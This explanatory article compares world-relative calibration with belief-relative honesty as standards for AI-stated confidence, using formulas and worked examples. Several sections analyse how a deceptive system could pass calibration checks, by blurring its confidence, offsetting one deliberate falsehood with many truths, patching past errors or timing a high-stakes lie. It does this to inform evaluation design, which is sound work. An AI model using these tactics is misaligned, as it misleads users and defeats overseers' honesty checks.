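# Honest AI uncertainty: matching the system's own beliefs or matching the facts

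## What do the two standards compare?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast amount of text to continue a passage in plausible words. Chatbots run on these models, and people constantly ask them factual questions. The answers nearly always include some sign of how sure the system is: a percentage, a "probably" or an "I think", or a flat assertion, which readers tend to take as a claim of certainty. Readers use that sign to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first.

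An AI system's stated confidence can be checked against the facts or against the system's own beliefs. Under the world-relative standard, stated confidence should match how often the claims are true, so 80% of the answers given at "80% sure" should be right. Under the belief-relative standard, it should match the speaker's own degree of belief, so a system that says "80% sure" should be 80% sure. Researchers have used the word "honesty" for both, so it helps to separate the quantities involved before looking at what anyone has measured.

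### A forecast and a chatbot's answer

Suppose a weather forecaster believes on Monday night that rain on Tuesday is 70% likely. Her credence, or degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), is 0.7. On air she might say 90% instead, because viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Her stated confidence is then 0.9. The outcome is whether it rains on Tuesday, written as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

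Meteorologists saw long ago that this leaves two separate things to grade. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) called the match between forecasters' judgments and their forecasts "consistency", and the match between the forecasts and the weather that followed "quality". A third kind of goodness, "value", is the benefit people get from acting on a forecast. The forecaster who says 90% fails on consistency on Monday night, before the weather is known.

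Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give as an example of an obscure fact the American television station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first appeared. Suppose a chatbot names a station and says it is about 80% sure. Its stated confidence is 0.8. The outcome is whether the station is right, which old broadcast schedules could settle. The credence is harder to identify, because nobody can find out what the chatbot really thinks by asking it, and it is an open question whether it has anything that should be called a credence. Researchers instead measure internal confidence, a signal inside the model or in its repeated answers, and use it as a stand-in for credence. The definitions only require us to suppose that there is a credence to compare with.

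### Checking against the facts

A speaker is calibrated if, among the claims made with confidence *p*, a share *p* are true. Of the days with a 70% forecast, it rains on 70%. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, write the condition as a conditional probability. With *s* for stated confidence:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

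Real systems miss this by some amount, and calibration error says by how much. The usual recipe sorts the answers into buckets by stated confidence, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bucket one takes the average stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, and notes the distance between them. The calibration error is the average of those distances, with each bucket weighted by its size:

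$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in bucket *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. The result depends somewhat on the width of the buckets, a weakness that Li and colleagues point out and that several variants of the formula are meant to correct.

Calibration doesn't measure whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and it matters to most users because they want to know which answers to distrust. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better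 than chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, rises with both poor calibration and poor discrimination, so lower is better.

An invented example shows how these measures vary. Three systems answer the same 100 questions and get the same 60 right. They differ only in the confidence they attach to their answers.

| System | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
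|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.6 on all 100 answers (60 right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Sorted | 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.3 on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Inflated | 0.99 on the first 50 (45 right), 0.8 on the other 50 (15 right) | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The flat system, an example from Yona and colleagues, gives every answer 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. With the sorted system, a user who checks only the 50 answers marked 0.3 will catch 35 of the 40 mistakes. The inflated system ranks the answers in the same order as the sorted one, so it has the same AUROC. A user who had learned that its "80%" means 30% could do just as well with it as with the sorted system, but one who believed the numbers would be badly misled. Its Brier score is worse than the flat system's.

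In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, language models' AUROC on factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its errors to 5% by not answering when unsure, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The reviewed studies date from 2024 and 2025 and include models as old as GPT-4, so newer systems may do better. Still, the simulation shows that a model can be well calibrated and yet poor at distinguishing its mistakes from what it knows.

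### Checking against the speaker

The belief-relative standard is shorter to write down. If *c* is the speaker's credence in a claim, then the report is honest when

$$s = c$$

and the natural measure of failure is the average distance between the two over *N* claims, the report-credence gap:

$$\text{report-credence gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\,s_i - c_i\,|$$

For the forecaster who believed 0.7 and said 0.9, the gap on that forecast is 0.2. The gap is the same whether or not it rains on Tuesday, because the formula doesn't include the outcome.

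This also means that one can judge honesty from a single statement, while judging calibration usually takes a long run of forecasts. A dry day after a 70% forecast of rain doesn't show that anything is wrong, since three in ten such days should be dry. The exception is total certainty, because one false claim made at 100% is enough to break calibration at that level. Calibration error averages the answers within a bucket before measuring the distance, so an answer that deserved more confidence can offset one that deserved less. The report-credence gap measures the distance for each answer first, so the errors can't offset each other.

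The belief-relative standard is also easier to meet in full, in principle. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on how to get AI systems to report what they know, considers plain answers rather than percentages. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. By these definitions, even a system that understands the world poorly can always give an honest answer, but nobody can promise to always give a true one. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early and long treatment of AI systems that do not lie, reflects the same asymmetry by using "truthful AI" for systems that rarely state falsehoods and "honest AI" for systems that are completely honest. It adds that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements would satisfy both definitions.

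Recent experimental papers calculate a close variant of the gap, with internal confidence in place of credence. When the system expresses its confidence in words instead of numbers, researchers measure the wording's decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the measure as the gap between internal confidence and decisiveness, combined across all the assertions in a response. Researchers call a good score "faithful calibration". The name is unfortunate because the score is calculated without checking whether the assertions are true, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) warns that the term differs significantly from calibration in the traditional sense.

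### Accuracy and Sincerity

Philosophers drew a version of this distinction before chatbots existed. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the British philosopher Bernard Williams identifies two basic virtues of truth: Accuracy, which means doing "the best you can to acquire true beliefs", and Sincerity, which means that "what you say reveals what you believe". He argues for them by imagining a small society without writing, whose members have to rely on one another's reports and so need informants who take care to find out and then say what they found. Even Richard Rorty, one of the philosophers the book attacks, called this part of the argument familiar and uncontroversial in his 2002 review for the London Review of Books.

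A person can have either virtue without the other. Colin McGinn, writing about the book in The New York Review of Books, imagined a cigarette company executive. The executive may know how harmful his product is but be unwilling to say so, which is a failure of Sincerity. Or he may sincerely believe that cigarettes are harmless because he has wishfully ignored the best evidence, which is a failure of Accuracy.

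Sincerity corresponds to the belief-relative standard, but Accuracy differs from calibration in two ways. First, Accuracy is a matter of taking care, and careful people can still be wrong. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a villager who cries that a bear is coming when it is an enemy in a bear suit. The cry is sincere and, as far as the villager can tell, accurate, but it is false. Second, and more importantly for AI, Accuracy concerns how the speaker forms beliefs about the world, whereas calibration compares the speaker's statements directly with the world, without examining the beliefs. If a chatbot's stated percentages are badly calibrated, its beliefs may be poor or it may be misreporting good ones, and the calibration error is the same in either case.

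*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, separates the steps much as Williams does. It scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. To identify the belief, it uses the answer the model gives when nothing in the conversation pushes it to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. A model can therefore score high on accuracy and low on honesty if its beliefs are true but it says something else.

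Researchers sometimes compute calibration on a model's internal probabilities and sometimes on the confidence expressed in its answers, so a report that "the model is well calibrated" could mean either. *The Polite Liar* (2025) is about the gap between the two. In its example, a student reads that invasions by the Sea Peoples around 1200 BCE caused a collapse. The answer presents this as settled fact and omits the model's internal uncertainty. Even if the internal probabilities are well calibrated, they don't help the student when the answer doesn't reflect them.

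### Two meanings of "honesty" in AI research

The machine-learning literature has never settled on one use of the word. For the world-relative use, the clearest case is Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*. They write down what they call the honesty alignment objective as an equation, in which the ideal confidence for a question *q* equals the model's accuracy on it:

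$$\text{Confidence}^*(q) = \text{Accuracy}(q)$$

When a model reports 80% confidence, "its answer should have an 80% chance of being correct". The training method EliCal defines accuracy on a question as the share of the model's possible answers that are right, and estimates it by sampling 20 answers and grading them. This gives each question its own target. The target doesn't include what the model believes, although EliCal uses an internal signal during training.

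By contrast, Yona and colleagues want faithful uncertainty, which they define as "aligning linguistic uncertainty with intrinsic uncertainty". The response should give the user "an honest signal of its internal state". A response can meet this definition even if its answer is wrong.

The same answer can meet one standard and fail the other. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a prompt for grading the honesty of responses from 1 to 5, in which the grader must check whether the model's confidence "aligns with response correctness". Answers that are confident and entirely wrong get the lowest mark. Yona and colleagues, however, call it an "honest mistake" when a model really is confident and is wrong.

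The survey by Li and colleagues shows how the two standards came to be mixed. It collects earlier definitions of honesty, which range from providing accurate information to refraining from statements the model does not believe, and settles on two requirements. Self-knowledge means that the model recognises what it knows and does not know, and self-expression means that it conveys its knowledge faithfully. These requirements sound largely belief-relative, but the survey's measures of confidence under self-knowledge are calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC, which all compare confidence with whether the answers are correct. The meaning of "epistemic honesty" has shifted in the same way. In *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) it means being open about the limits of one's knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) it means making claims in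 proportion to their justification, which is closer to an evidence-relative standard, where stated confidence should match what the speaker's evidence supports.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) defines honesty as a model stating what it believes, so it needs a way to determine what the model believes. It assumes that when a commonly used model gives a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question, the model is more likely making something up than reporting a false belief. Correctness can then serve as a rough guide to belief. This seems reasonable for ordinary trivia, but the paper does not extend the assumption to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model may well have absorbed those misconceptions from its training text, and judging its honesty by correctness would then count a sincere error as dishonesty.

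*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that dishonesty has a clear meaning in the cases where researchers can look inside a model and determine what it takes to be true. In other cases, it calls the concept "operationally undefined". Research on honesty often measures correctness instead, probably in large part because an answer key is much easier to get than a reading of a model's beliefs.

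## Can a report meet one standard and fail the other?

Grading honesty with an answer key makes sense if speakers who do well on one standard also do well on the other. A short proof partly guarantees this in one direction. But a speaker can be perfectly honest but badly calibrated, or perfectly calibrated but dishonest, as a few hypothetical examples show.

### Four reporters

Four reporters each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The candid reporter has a credence of 0.9 in half of its answers and 0.3 in the other half. Both credences are accurate, and it states them. The mistaken reporter has a credence of 0.9 in every answer and says so. The blurring reporter has the same accurate credences as the candid one but says 60% every time. The boastful reporter has a credence of 0.7 in every answer and says 90%.

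| Reporter | Credence | Stated confidence | Report-credence gap | Calibration error of credences | Calibration error of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.3 on 50 (15 right) | Same as credence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistaken | 0.9 on all (60 right) | 0.9 on all | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blurring | 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.3 on 50 (15 right) | 0.6 on all | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
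| Boastful | 0.7 on all (60 right) | 0.9 on all | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The mistaken reporter fully meets the belief-relative standard but misses the world-relative one by 0.3. The blurring reporter meets the world-relative standard, because its calibration is perfect, but every statement it makes misrepresents its credence. The 60% it reports is 0.3 below its credence in the answers it trusts and 0.3 above its credence in the ones it doubts.

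A grader who sees only the answers and the answer key can't tell the mistaken reporter from the boastful one, because both say 90% a hundred times and are right 60 times. The grader also can't tell the blurring reporter from an honest speaker who has no idea which of its answers are right and so has a credence of 0.6 in each. Within each pair, the statements and outcomes are identical but the report-credence gap differs, so no score computed from statements and outcomes alone can measure that gap.

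### What a small gap guarantees

Honesty does carry some calibration with it. Keep *c* for credence and *s* for stated confidence, write *y* for the outcome and E for a long-run average, and give each distinct value of *s* its own bucket. The argument needs one condition, that the report depends on the outcome only through the credence:

$$E[y \mid c, s] = E[y \mid c]$$

The condition requires that, among answers in which the speaker has the same credence, those it reports at 90% are right just as often as those it reports at 60%. Speakers who round their credences, always add ten points, or pick a number by rolling a die all meet it.

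Now take all the answers that come with some particular stated confidence *s*. Under the condition, the distance between the share right and *s* splits into two parts:

$$E[y \mid s] - s = E\bigl[\,E[y \mid c] - c \;\big|\; s\,\bigr] + E[\,c - s \mid s\,]$$

The first part is how far the facts differ from the credences behind those answers, and the second is how far those credences differ from the report. Positive and negative differences may cancel, so the distance on the left can't exceed the sum of their average sizes. Averaging over all values of *s* gives

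$$\text{calibration error of reports} \;\le\; \text{report-credence gap} + \text{calibration error of credences}$$

The inequality holds for all four reporters. It is 0 ≤ 0 + 0 for the candid one, 0.3 ≤ 0 + 0.3 for the mistaken one, 0 ≤ 0.3 + 0 for the blurring one, and 0.3 ≤ 0.2 + 0.1 for the boastful one. The boastful reporter reaches the limit because its two errors are in the same direction. Its beliefs are overconfident, and it reports more confidence than it has.

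The inequality also gives a lower bound on the gap. Suppose an overseer has good reason to think that a system's credences have a calibration error of at most 0.05, and finds a calibration error of 0.30 in its statements. Then the gap must be at least 0.25.

### When the report contains more than the credence

Without this condition, the inequality can fail badly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with two cases, one true and one false, to show that calibration error can jump. A speaker with a credence of 0.5 in both is perfectly calibrated. If it keeps that credence but says 51% for the true claim and 49% for the false one, each number is only 0.01 from its credence, but the calibration error is 0.49, because everything it states at 51% is true and everything it states at 49% is false. The stated numbers reveal which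 claim is true, information that the credence of 0.5 doesn't contain.

Grouping reports into buckets can hide the jump. With five equal buckets, 49% and 51% fall into the same bucket and the measured error is 0, but with ten they fall into different buckets and the error is 0.49.

For language models, a measured internal confidence stands in for the credence. If that measurement misses something that influences the model's wording, the condition fails, and a large calibration error no longer proves a large gap.

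The distance to calibration, a measure of miscalibration defined by Błasiok and colleagues, avoids the problem. It is the average distance from a set of reports to the nearest perfectly calibrated set. In the two-claim example it is 0.01, because moving both reports to 50% makes them perfectly calibrated. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that for this measure the inequality holds between any two sets of numbers, without conditions. But nobody can compute the distance exactly from reports and outcomes alone. One substitute that Błasiok and colleagues propose is never smaller than the true distance, but it can be 0.1 when the true distance is 0.01.

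### Why calibrated reports can be far from the credences

The inequality limits how large the calibration error can be for a given gap, but the gap can be large even when the calibration error is small. Overstatements and understatements can cancel out in the calibration error, as the blurring reporter's do, but not in the gap.

Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, worked out how much blurring of this kind a calibration test permits. In their example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, so a truthful forecaster says 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day. A second forecaster blurs these into 60% and 40%, and a third exaggerates them into 100% and 0%. Over ten days, it rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and two of the five with a 40% forecast, so the blurred forecasts pass the test, as the truthful ones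 do. The exaggerated forecasts fail because it rains on only four of the five days with a 100% forecast. Yet over the same ten days, the forecaster who blurs has a larger report-credence gap (0.24) than the one who exaggerates (0.20).

In their general result, an expert who knows the true probabilities and is tested indefinitely can pass by merging high and low truthful forecasts in any proportions, provided each merged forecast equals the average of the forecasts that went into it. No other long-run mix of forecasts passes. Calibration therefore stops such an expert from systematically exaggerating, but lets it withhold nearly everything it knows. Jain and Perchet describe a possible motive for withholding. A financial platform gains a reputation from precise forecasts, but users spend less time on the site when the forecasts are too precise, so coarse forecasts may serve the platform best.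 They also cite an older proof that an expert who knows nothing about the process can produce calibrated forecasts.

On a limited number of answers, the usual measure can even favour a speaker who gives the same vague number every time over one who reports the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers claims whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest speaker who knows these probabilities hardly ever gives the same number twice. Each statement is then alone in its bucket, so the share right there is 0 or 1 and the calibration error is at least 1/3. A speaker who says 50% to everything gets an error close to zero. Wider buckets reduce the honest speaker's penalty but don't remove the bias. Under every calibration measure known before the one in this paper, replacing all of a speaker's reports with their average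 never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes.

They propose a measure on which honest reports have the lowest expected error. It sorts answers into two buckets at a random boundary, squares the total error in each, and averages over boundaries. If the 100 questions are a random draw from an even mix of the two kinds in the table, the candid reporter's expected error is 0.0015, lower than the blurring reporter's 0.0024. But both errors shrink towards zero as the number of questions grows, because any sound measure of calibration must approach zero for a calibrated speaker, and the blurring reporter is calibrated too.

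A speaker can also give calibrated reports without having accurate credences. Suppose the mistaken reporter keeps its credence of 0.9 but learns to say 60%. Its calibration error falls from 0.3 to 0, while the gap between its report and its credence rises from 0 to 0.3. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to attach confidence levels to its answers in arithmetic. They noted that a model could similarly be calibrated by imitating a calibrated individual without sharing that individual's beliefs. They thought this unlikely for GPT-3, since its strengths in mathematics differ greatly from people's and copied human confidence would not fit them.

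That is a reasonable answer to the worry about imitation, but it doesn't touch blurring. The confidence labels in their training data were GPT-3's average accuracy on each type of problem. By their own account this could put a low-confidence label on "10 × 10 = 100", because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. (Whether training of this kind teaches a model to report what it believes is a separate question.)

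### One falsehood among nine truths

Blurring spreads the dishonesty evenly, but a speaker can also concentrate it on a single claim. *Truthful AI* describes a system that makes ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false, and gives each a probability of 90%. Nine in ten are true, so the system is perfectly calibrated. But it misleads listeners slightly about the true statements and severely about the false one.

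If the system knows which statement is false, its credences are 1 for the nine truths and 0 for the falsehood. The gap is then (9 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 10 = 0.18, and half of it comes from the false statement. Reporting 90% for every statement overshoots the system's credence in the falsehood by 0.9 and undershoots its credence in each truth by 0.1. The trick works because the nine undershoots total 0.9 and exactly cancel the overshoot.

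A forecaster can do the same thing over time. If it has rained too seldom after her 70% forecasts, she can say 70% on days when she is sure of rain, until it has rained after 70% of those forecasts. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found that every existing calibration measure for sequential forecasts was far from rewarding honesty. In some simple cases, a dishonest forecaster could get a penalty of nearly zero while an honest one's penalty kept growing with the number of forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) distinguishes this "patching up" of past errors from hedging against future outcomes, which can also lower a forecaster's penalty.

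If a system makes enough honest statements, a calibration test can miss a falsehood even when the system does nothing to offset it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 statements with 90% confidence. It is honest and well calibrated in 999 of them, but knows the last is false. That falsehood lowers the expected share of true statements by 0.09 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the share by about one point. Adding more honest statements makes the falsehood even harder to detect, because its effect shrinks in proportion to the number of statements, while the chance variation shrinks only with the square root of that number.

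The system can also choose when to lie. *Truthful AI* compares this to a person who is scrupulously truthful to win trust and then tells one high-stakes lie. An average over statements gives that lie the same weight as a remark about the weather. This tactic works less well at high stated confidence, because a speaker who says 99.9% can be wrong only about once in 1,000 such statements and stay calibrated.

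### Does finer grouping close the loophole?

If averaging over all questions hides a misreport, the grader can check calibration separately for medical questions, legal questions and so on. Computer scientists call a stricter version of this check multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups at once.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea, gives a toy case similar to the blurring reporter. The true probability is 1 in one half of a population and 0 in the other, so predicting 1/2 for everyone is calibrated overall. If the predictions must also be calibrated within the first half, they have to be 1 for that half and 0 for the other. Likewise, if the blurring reporter's 50 good answers are all about geography and its 50 poor ones about television, a grader who checks each subject separately finds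 90% right in geography and 30% in television, although the reporter stated 60% for both.

Grouping statements also reveals falsehoods concentrated on one topic. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 statements, each with 90% confidence. It is honest and calibrated, except that it knows 30 of its 100 statements about its maker's products are false. Over the whole set, those 30 lower the share of true statements by 0.27 points, which is within the usual chance variation of 0.3 points. Among the 100 product statements, about 63 are true instead of the expected 90, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

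But the grader has to think of the right group. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that the choice depends on the available data and computing power. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models by looking at how error rates vary between sub-groups of answers with the same confidence. The method gives a lower bound on the variation hidden by the average, so a low result doesn't show that the variation is small.

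Measuring calibration also requires a large enough group of statements, because one false statement in ten doesn't prove that the speaker is dishonest or poorly calibrated. An honest, well-calibrated speaker who claims 90% confidence in each of ten statements has about a 65% chance of being wrong at least once.

Finer grouping has a more basic limit, which is that it compares the reports with the facts in more detail, and this brings the reports closer to the credences only if the credences fit the facts in that same detail. The honest speaker with a credence of 0.6 in everything fails the geography and television test just as the blurring reporter does, though it has hidden nothing. The mistaken reporter who has learned to say 60% while still believing 90% passes however finely the grader divides the questions, as long as 60% of the answers in each group are right.

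### Does better discrimination close it?

The other reply is to demand better discrimination, which the Brier score rewards. The candid and blurring reporters state the same numbers as the sorted and flat systems in the earlier table, so they too score 0.15 and 0.24, and the difference has an exact meaning. If the credences are calibrated and the earlier condition holds, then

$$E[(s-y)^2] - E[(c-y)^2] = E[(s-c)^2]$$

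The left side is the Brier score of the reports minus the Brier score of the credences, here 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. The right side is the average squared distance between report and credence, here 0.3² = 0.09. So a speaker of this kind must be honest if it achieves the best Brier score its credences allow, and if it comes close, the gap between its reports and its credences must be small.

The grader sees only the 0.24. To learn that a score of 0.15 was possible, the grader would need the speaker's credences, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary. Gopalan and Hu describe the same difficulty in comparing a predictor with the true probabilities. A large squared error may mean that the outcomes are random, or that they only look random to the predictor. Likewise, a poor score on hard questions could come from honest ignorance or from knowledge that the speaker withheld.

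*Beyond calibration* (2022) shows that a classifier can be calibrated and as accurate as possible in its yes-or-no verdicts while every one of its confidence scores differs from the true probability. For instance, suppose half the claims have a 0.9 probability of being true, the other half have a probability of 0.7, and the classifier reports 0.8 for all of them. Its reports are calibrated and "true" is the best verdict on every claim, but each report is off by 0.1.

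Stating the single falsehood with 90% confidence among 1,000 statements raises the Brier score by about 0.0008, which, like the change in calibration, is too small to distinguish from noise. *Truthful AI* suggests supplementing averages with a worst-case search, in which testers look for the inputs that produce a system's most serious falsehoods. It concedes that requiring a system to have no such falsehoods may be too demanding, since systems like today's probably behave erratically on some inputs.

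Yona and colleagues present faithful uncertainty as a guarantee about each individual answer, but researchers lose that guarantee if they publish only an average. If a system states a known falsehood with 90% confidence, this adds only 0.0009 to the average gap between its stated and internal confidence over 1,000 statements. An overseer who can measure internal confidence should therefore look at the largest gaps as well as the average.

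## Could the evidence set the standard instead?

Suppose a user pastes a ferry timetable into a chatbot and asks whether the Sunday ferry runs. The timetable shows no Sunday ferry, but the chatbot overlooks this, relies on what it learned in training, and says it is 90% sure that the ferry runs. It is 90% sure, so the statement is honest. The chatbot may also be calibrated over many such questions. Its fault is that it didn't use the better information in the timetable.

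The evidence-relative standard picks out this fault. It requires stated confidence *s* to match the probability of the claim given the speaker's evidence *E*:

$$s = P(\text{claim} \mid E)$$

### Parfit's three senses of "wrong"

In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit drew a three-way distinction of this kind for acts by people who don't know everything relevant. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the person's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the person believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and that those beliefs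 were true.

The essay's example is a baby with a piece of poisoned candy. A passer-by who thinks the candy is harmless and lets the baby eat it acts wrongly relative to the facts but not relative to his beliefs. If he has noticed a label reading "POISONOUS TO INFANTS" and failed to conclude that the candy is dangerous, he also acts wrongly relative to the evidence.

Applied to the ferry, the distinction gives three different numbers. Suppose the operator has put on an extra sailing without announcing it, so the ferry does run. The fact-relative number is 1, and the belief-relative number is the chatbot's credence, 0.9. The evidence-relative number takes some arithmetic. Assume that 90% of the ferries for which the chatbot's training suggests a Sunday service do have one, and that timetables leave out 1% of the ferries that run and 99% of those that don't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising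 a probability in light of evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{runs} \mid \text{not in timetable}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.08$$

Three chatbots might answer the question on the day of the extra sailing. The honest one reads the timetable and says what it then believes. The lucky one also reads it but says 90% to please a user who wants to travel. The careless one is the chatbot that overlooked the timetable.

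| Report | Credence | Stated confidence | Distance from outcome | Distance from credence | Distance from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucky | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Careless | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.82 |

The honest report is the worst of the three when judged by the facts, because an unannounced ferry turned up. If the reports are judged by belief, only the lucky one fails, because it was a lie. Only the honest report passes when judged by the evidence, and by that standard the lie is no worse than the oversight.

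The world-relative standard is more lenient than the fact-relative verdict on a single claim. It requires only that stated probabilities match outcomes over many claims, so even the careless chatbot can meet it. Suppose 1,000 users each paste in a timetable and ask about a different ferry, and 900 of the ferries run. The timetables omit 9 of those 900 and 99 of the 100 that don't run. A chatbot that ignores the timetables and always says 90% has a calibration error of 0. Its report-credence gap is also 0, because it believes what it says. Yet it has told 99 people whose timetables correctly omitted a ferry that the ferry would probably run. If it had used the timetables, it would have said 8% for the 108 omitted ferries and 99.9% for the 892 listed ones, and it would still have been calibrated.

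A grader could catch the careless chatbot by checking its calibration separately for listed and missing ferries. The evidence-relative standard suggests this grouping, which sorts questions by the information the speaker had.

### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* bases a rule for AI systems on a similar idea. The rule prohibits negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

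An evaluator first uses everything known by the time of the evaluation to estimate how likely the statement is to be false, and judges whether that is too likely given how confidently the system stated it. A claim that is more than 50% likely to be true can still fail if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves. The evaluator then asks whether an AI system could have known better at the time. This depends on what information the system had, what it could easily have looked up, and what its developer should reasonably have given it. The evaluator doesn't ask why the system made the statement.

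The evaluator can judge what was feasible by comparing the system with others. In the paper's example, an AI system that sells hats claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems in the same business would give a significantly more truthful answer or say they don't know. Judging each system by its own ability would reward companies for deploying weak ones. The comparison doesn't work if every system in the business has the same incentive to exaggerate. The paper suggests that evaluators could then build their own system to compare with, though this could be expensive.

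*Truthful AI* recommends this rule over a demand for perfect truth because no system can meet that demand, and because it would be unfair to penalise a false statement that all the information at the time supported. It also recommends the rule over sincerity alone, partly because outsiders can't easily establish what a system believes, and partly because a system can satisfy a sincerity rule by changing its beliefs. Suppose a ferry company trains a chatbot with rewards for honesty and for saying that its ferries run. The chatbot could earn both rewards by coming to believe that they always run. It would then pass every honesty check, but a timetable in the conversation would still show that its answers were negligent. A large system might also have many parts, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false.

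The rule is only partly evidence-relative, because a careless answer can pass by luck. In one version, a stated probability isn't negligent if it lies between the evaluators' probability and that of benchmark AI systems. On the day of the extra sailing, the evaluators know that the ferry ran, so their figure is 1. A benchmark system that reads the timetable gives 0.08. The careless chatbot's 0.9 lies between them, so it is acceptable. On an ordinary Sunday, the evaluators' figure is 0, and the same 0.9 is far outside the range. This is reasonable for a rule meant to reduce the number of actual falsehoods, but it makes the verdict depend partly on something the chatbot couldn't have known.

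### What is a language model's evidence?

The Philosophers' Magazine, discussing Parfit, distinguishes what someone ought to do given the available evidence from what she ought to do given the evidence available *to her*. For a language model, these two standards can lead to opposite verdicts.

If the model's evidence is its training data, 90% is the right answer about the ferry, and the model isn't at fault for ignoring the timetable. But a model can't reread its training text. If one notice among billions of words announced the end of the Sunday service and left no trace in the model, it would be odd to say the model has that evidence, just as it would be odd to say it of a person who read the notice years ago and forgot it.

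If the prompt (the text supplied in the conversation) is included, the timetable counts as evidence and the right answer is 8%. Suppose instead that the user doesn't paste in the timetable, but the chatbot could find it with one search. Saying 90% is right if we judge the chatbot only by its prompt and training, but it can be negligent under the rule in *Truthful AI*, which also counts information the system could easily access. If the chatbot finds a false timetable on a site it had good reason to trust, repeating the error isn't negligent under this rule.

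A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, are the most awkward candidate for evidence. Suppose a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, shows that the model registered the missing Sunday ferry but its answer didn't reflect it. This could be called evidence that the model had and failed to use, or it could be called the model's internal confidence, in which case the 90% fails the belief-relative standard as well. Activations might also contain a signal that usually precedes mistakes. If that signal counts as evidence, the model should say less than 90% whenever it appears, even without a timetable.

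In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) doubt that it makes sense yet to say a language model has evidence. People get evidence by observing the world or communicating with others, and training on images as well as text doesn't in itself give a model perception. They conclude that the Bayesian rule for revising credences doesn't apply to present models. However, the belief changes they consider are retraining and direct editing, which outsiders impose on the model. Pasting a timetable into a conversation is more like telling someone something, and they accept that people get evidence that way. Their conclusion therefore seems too strong for chatbots that answer from documents.

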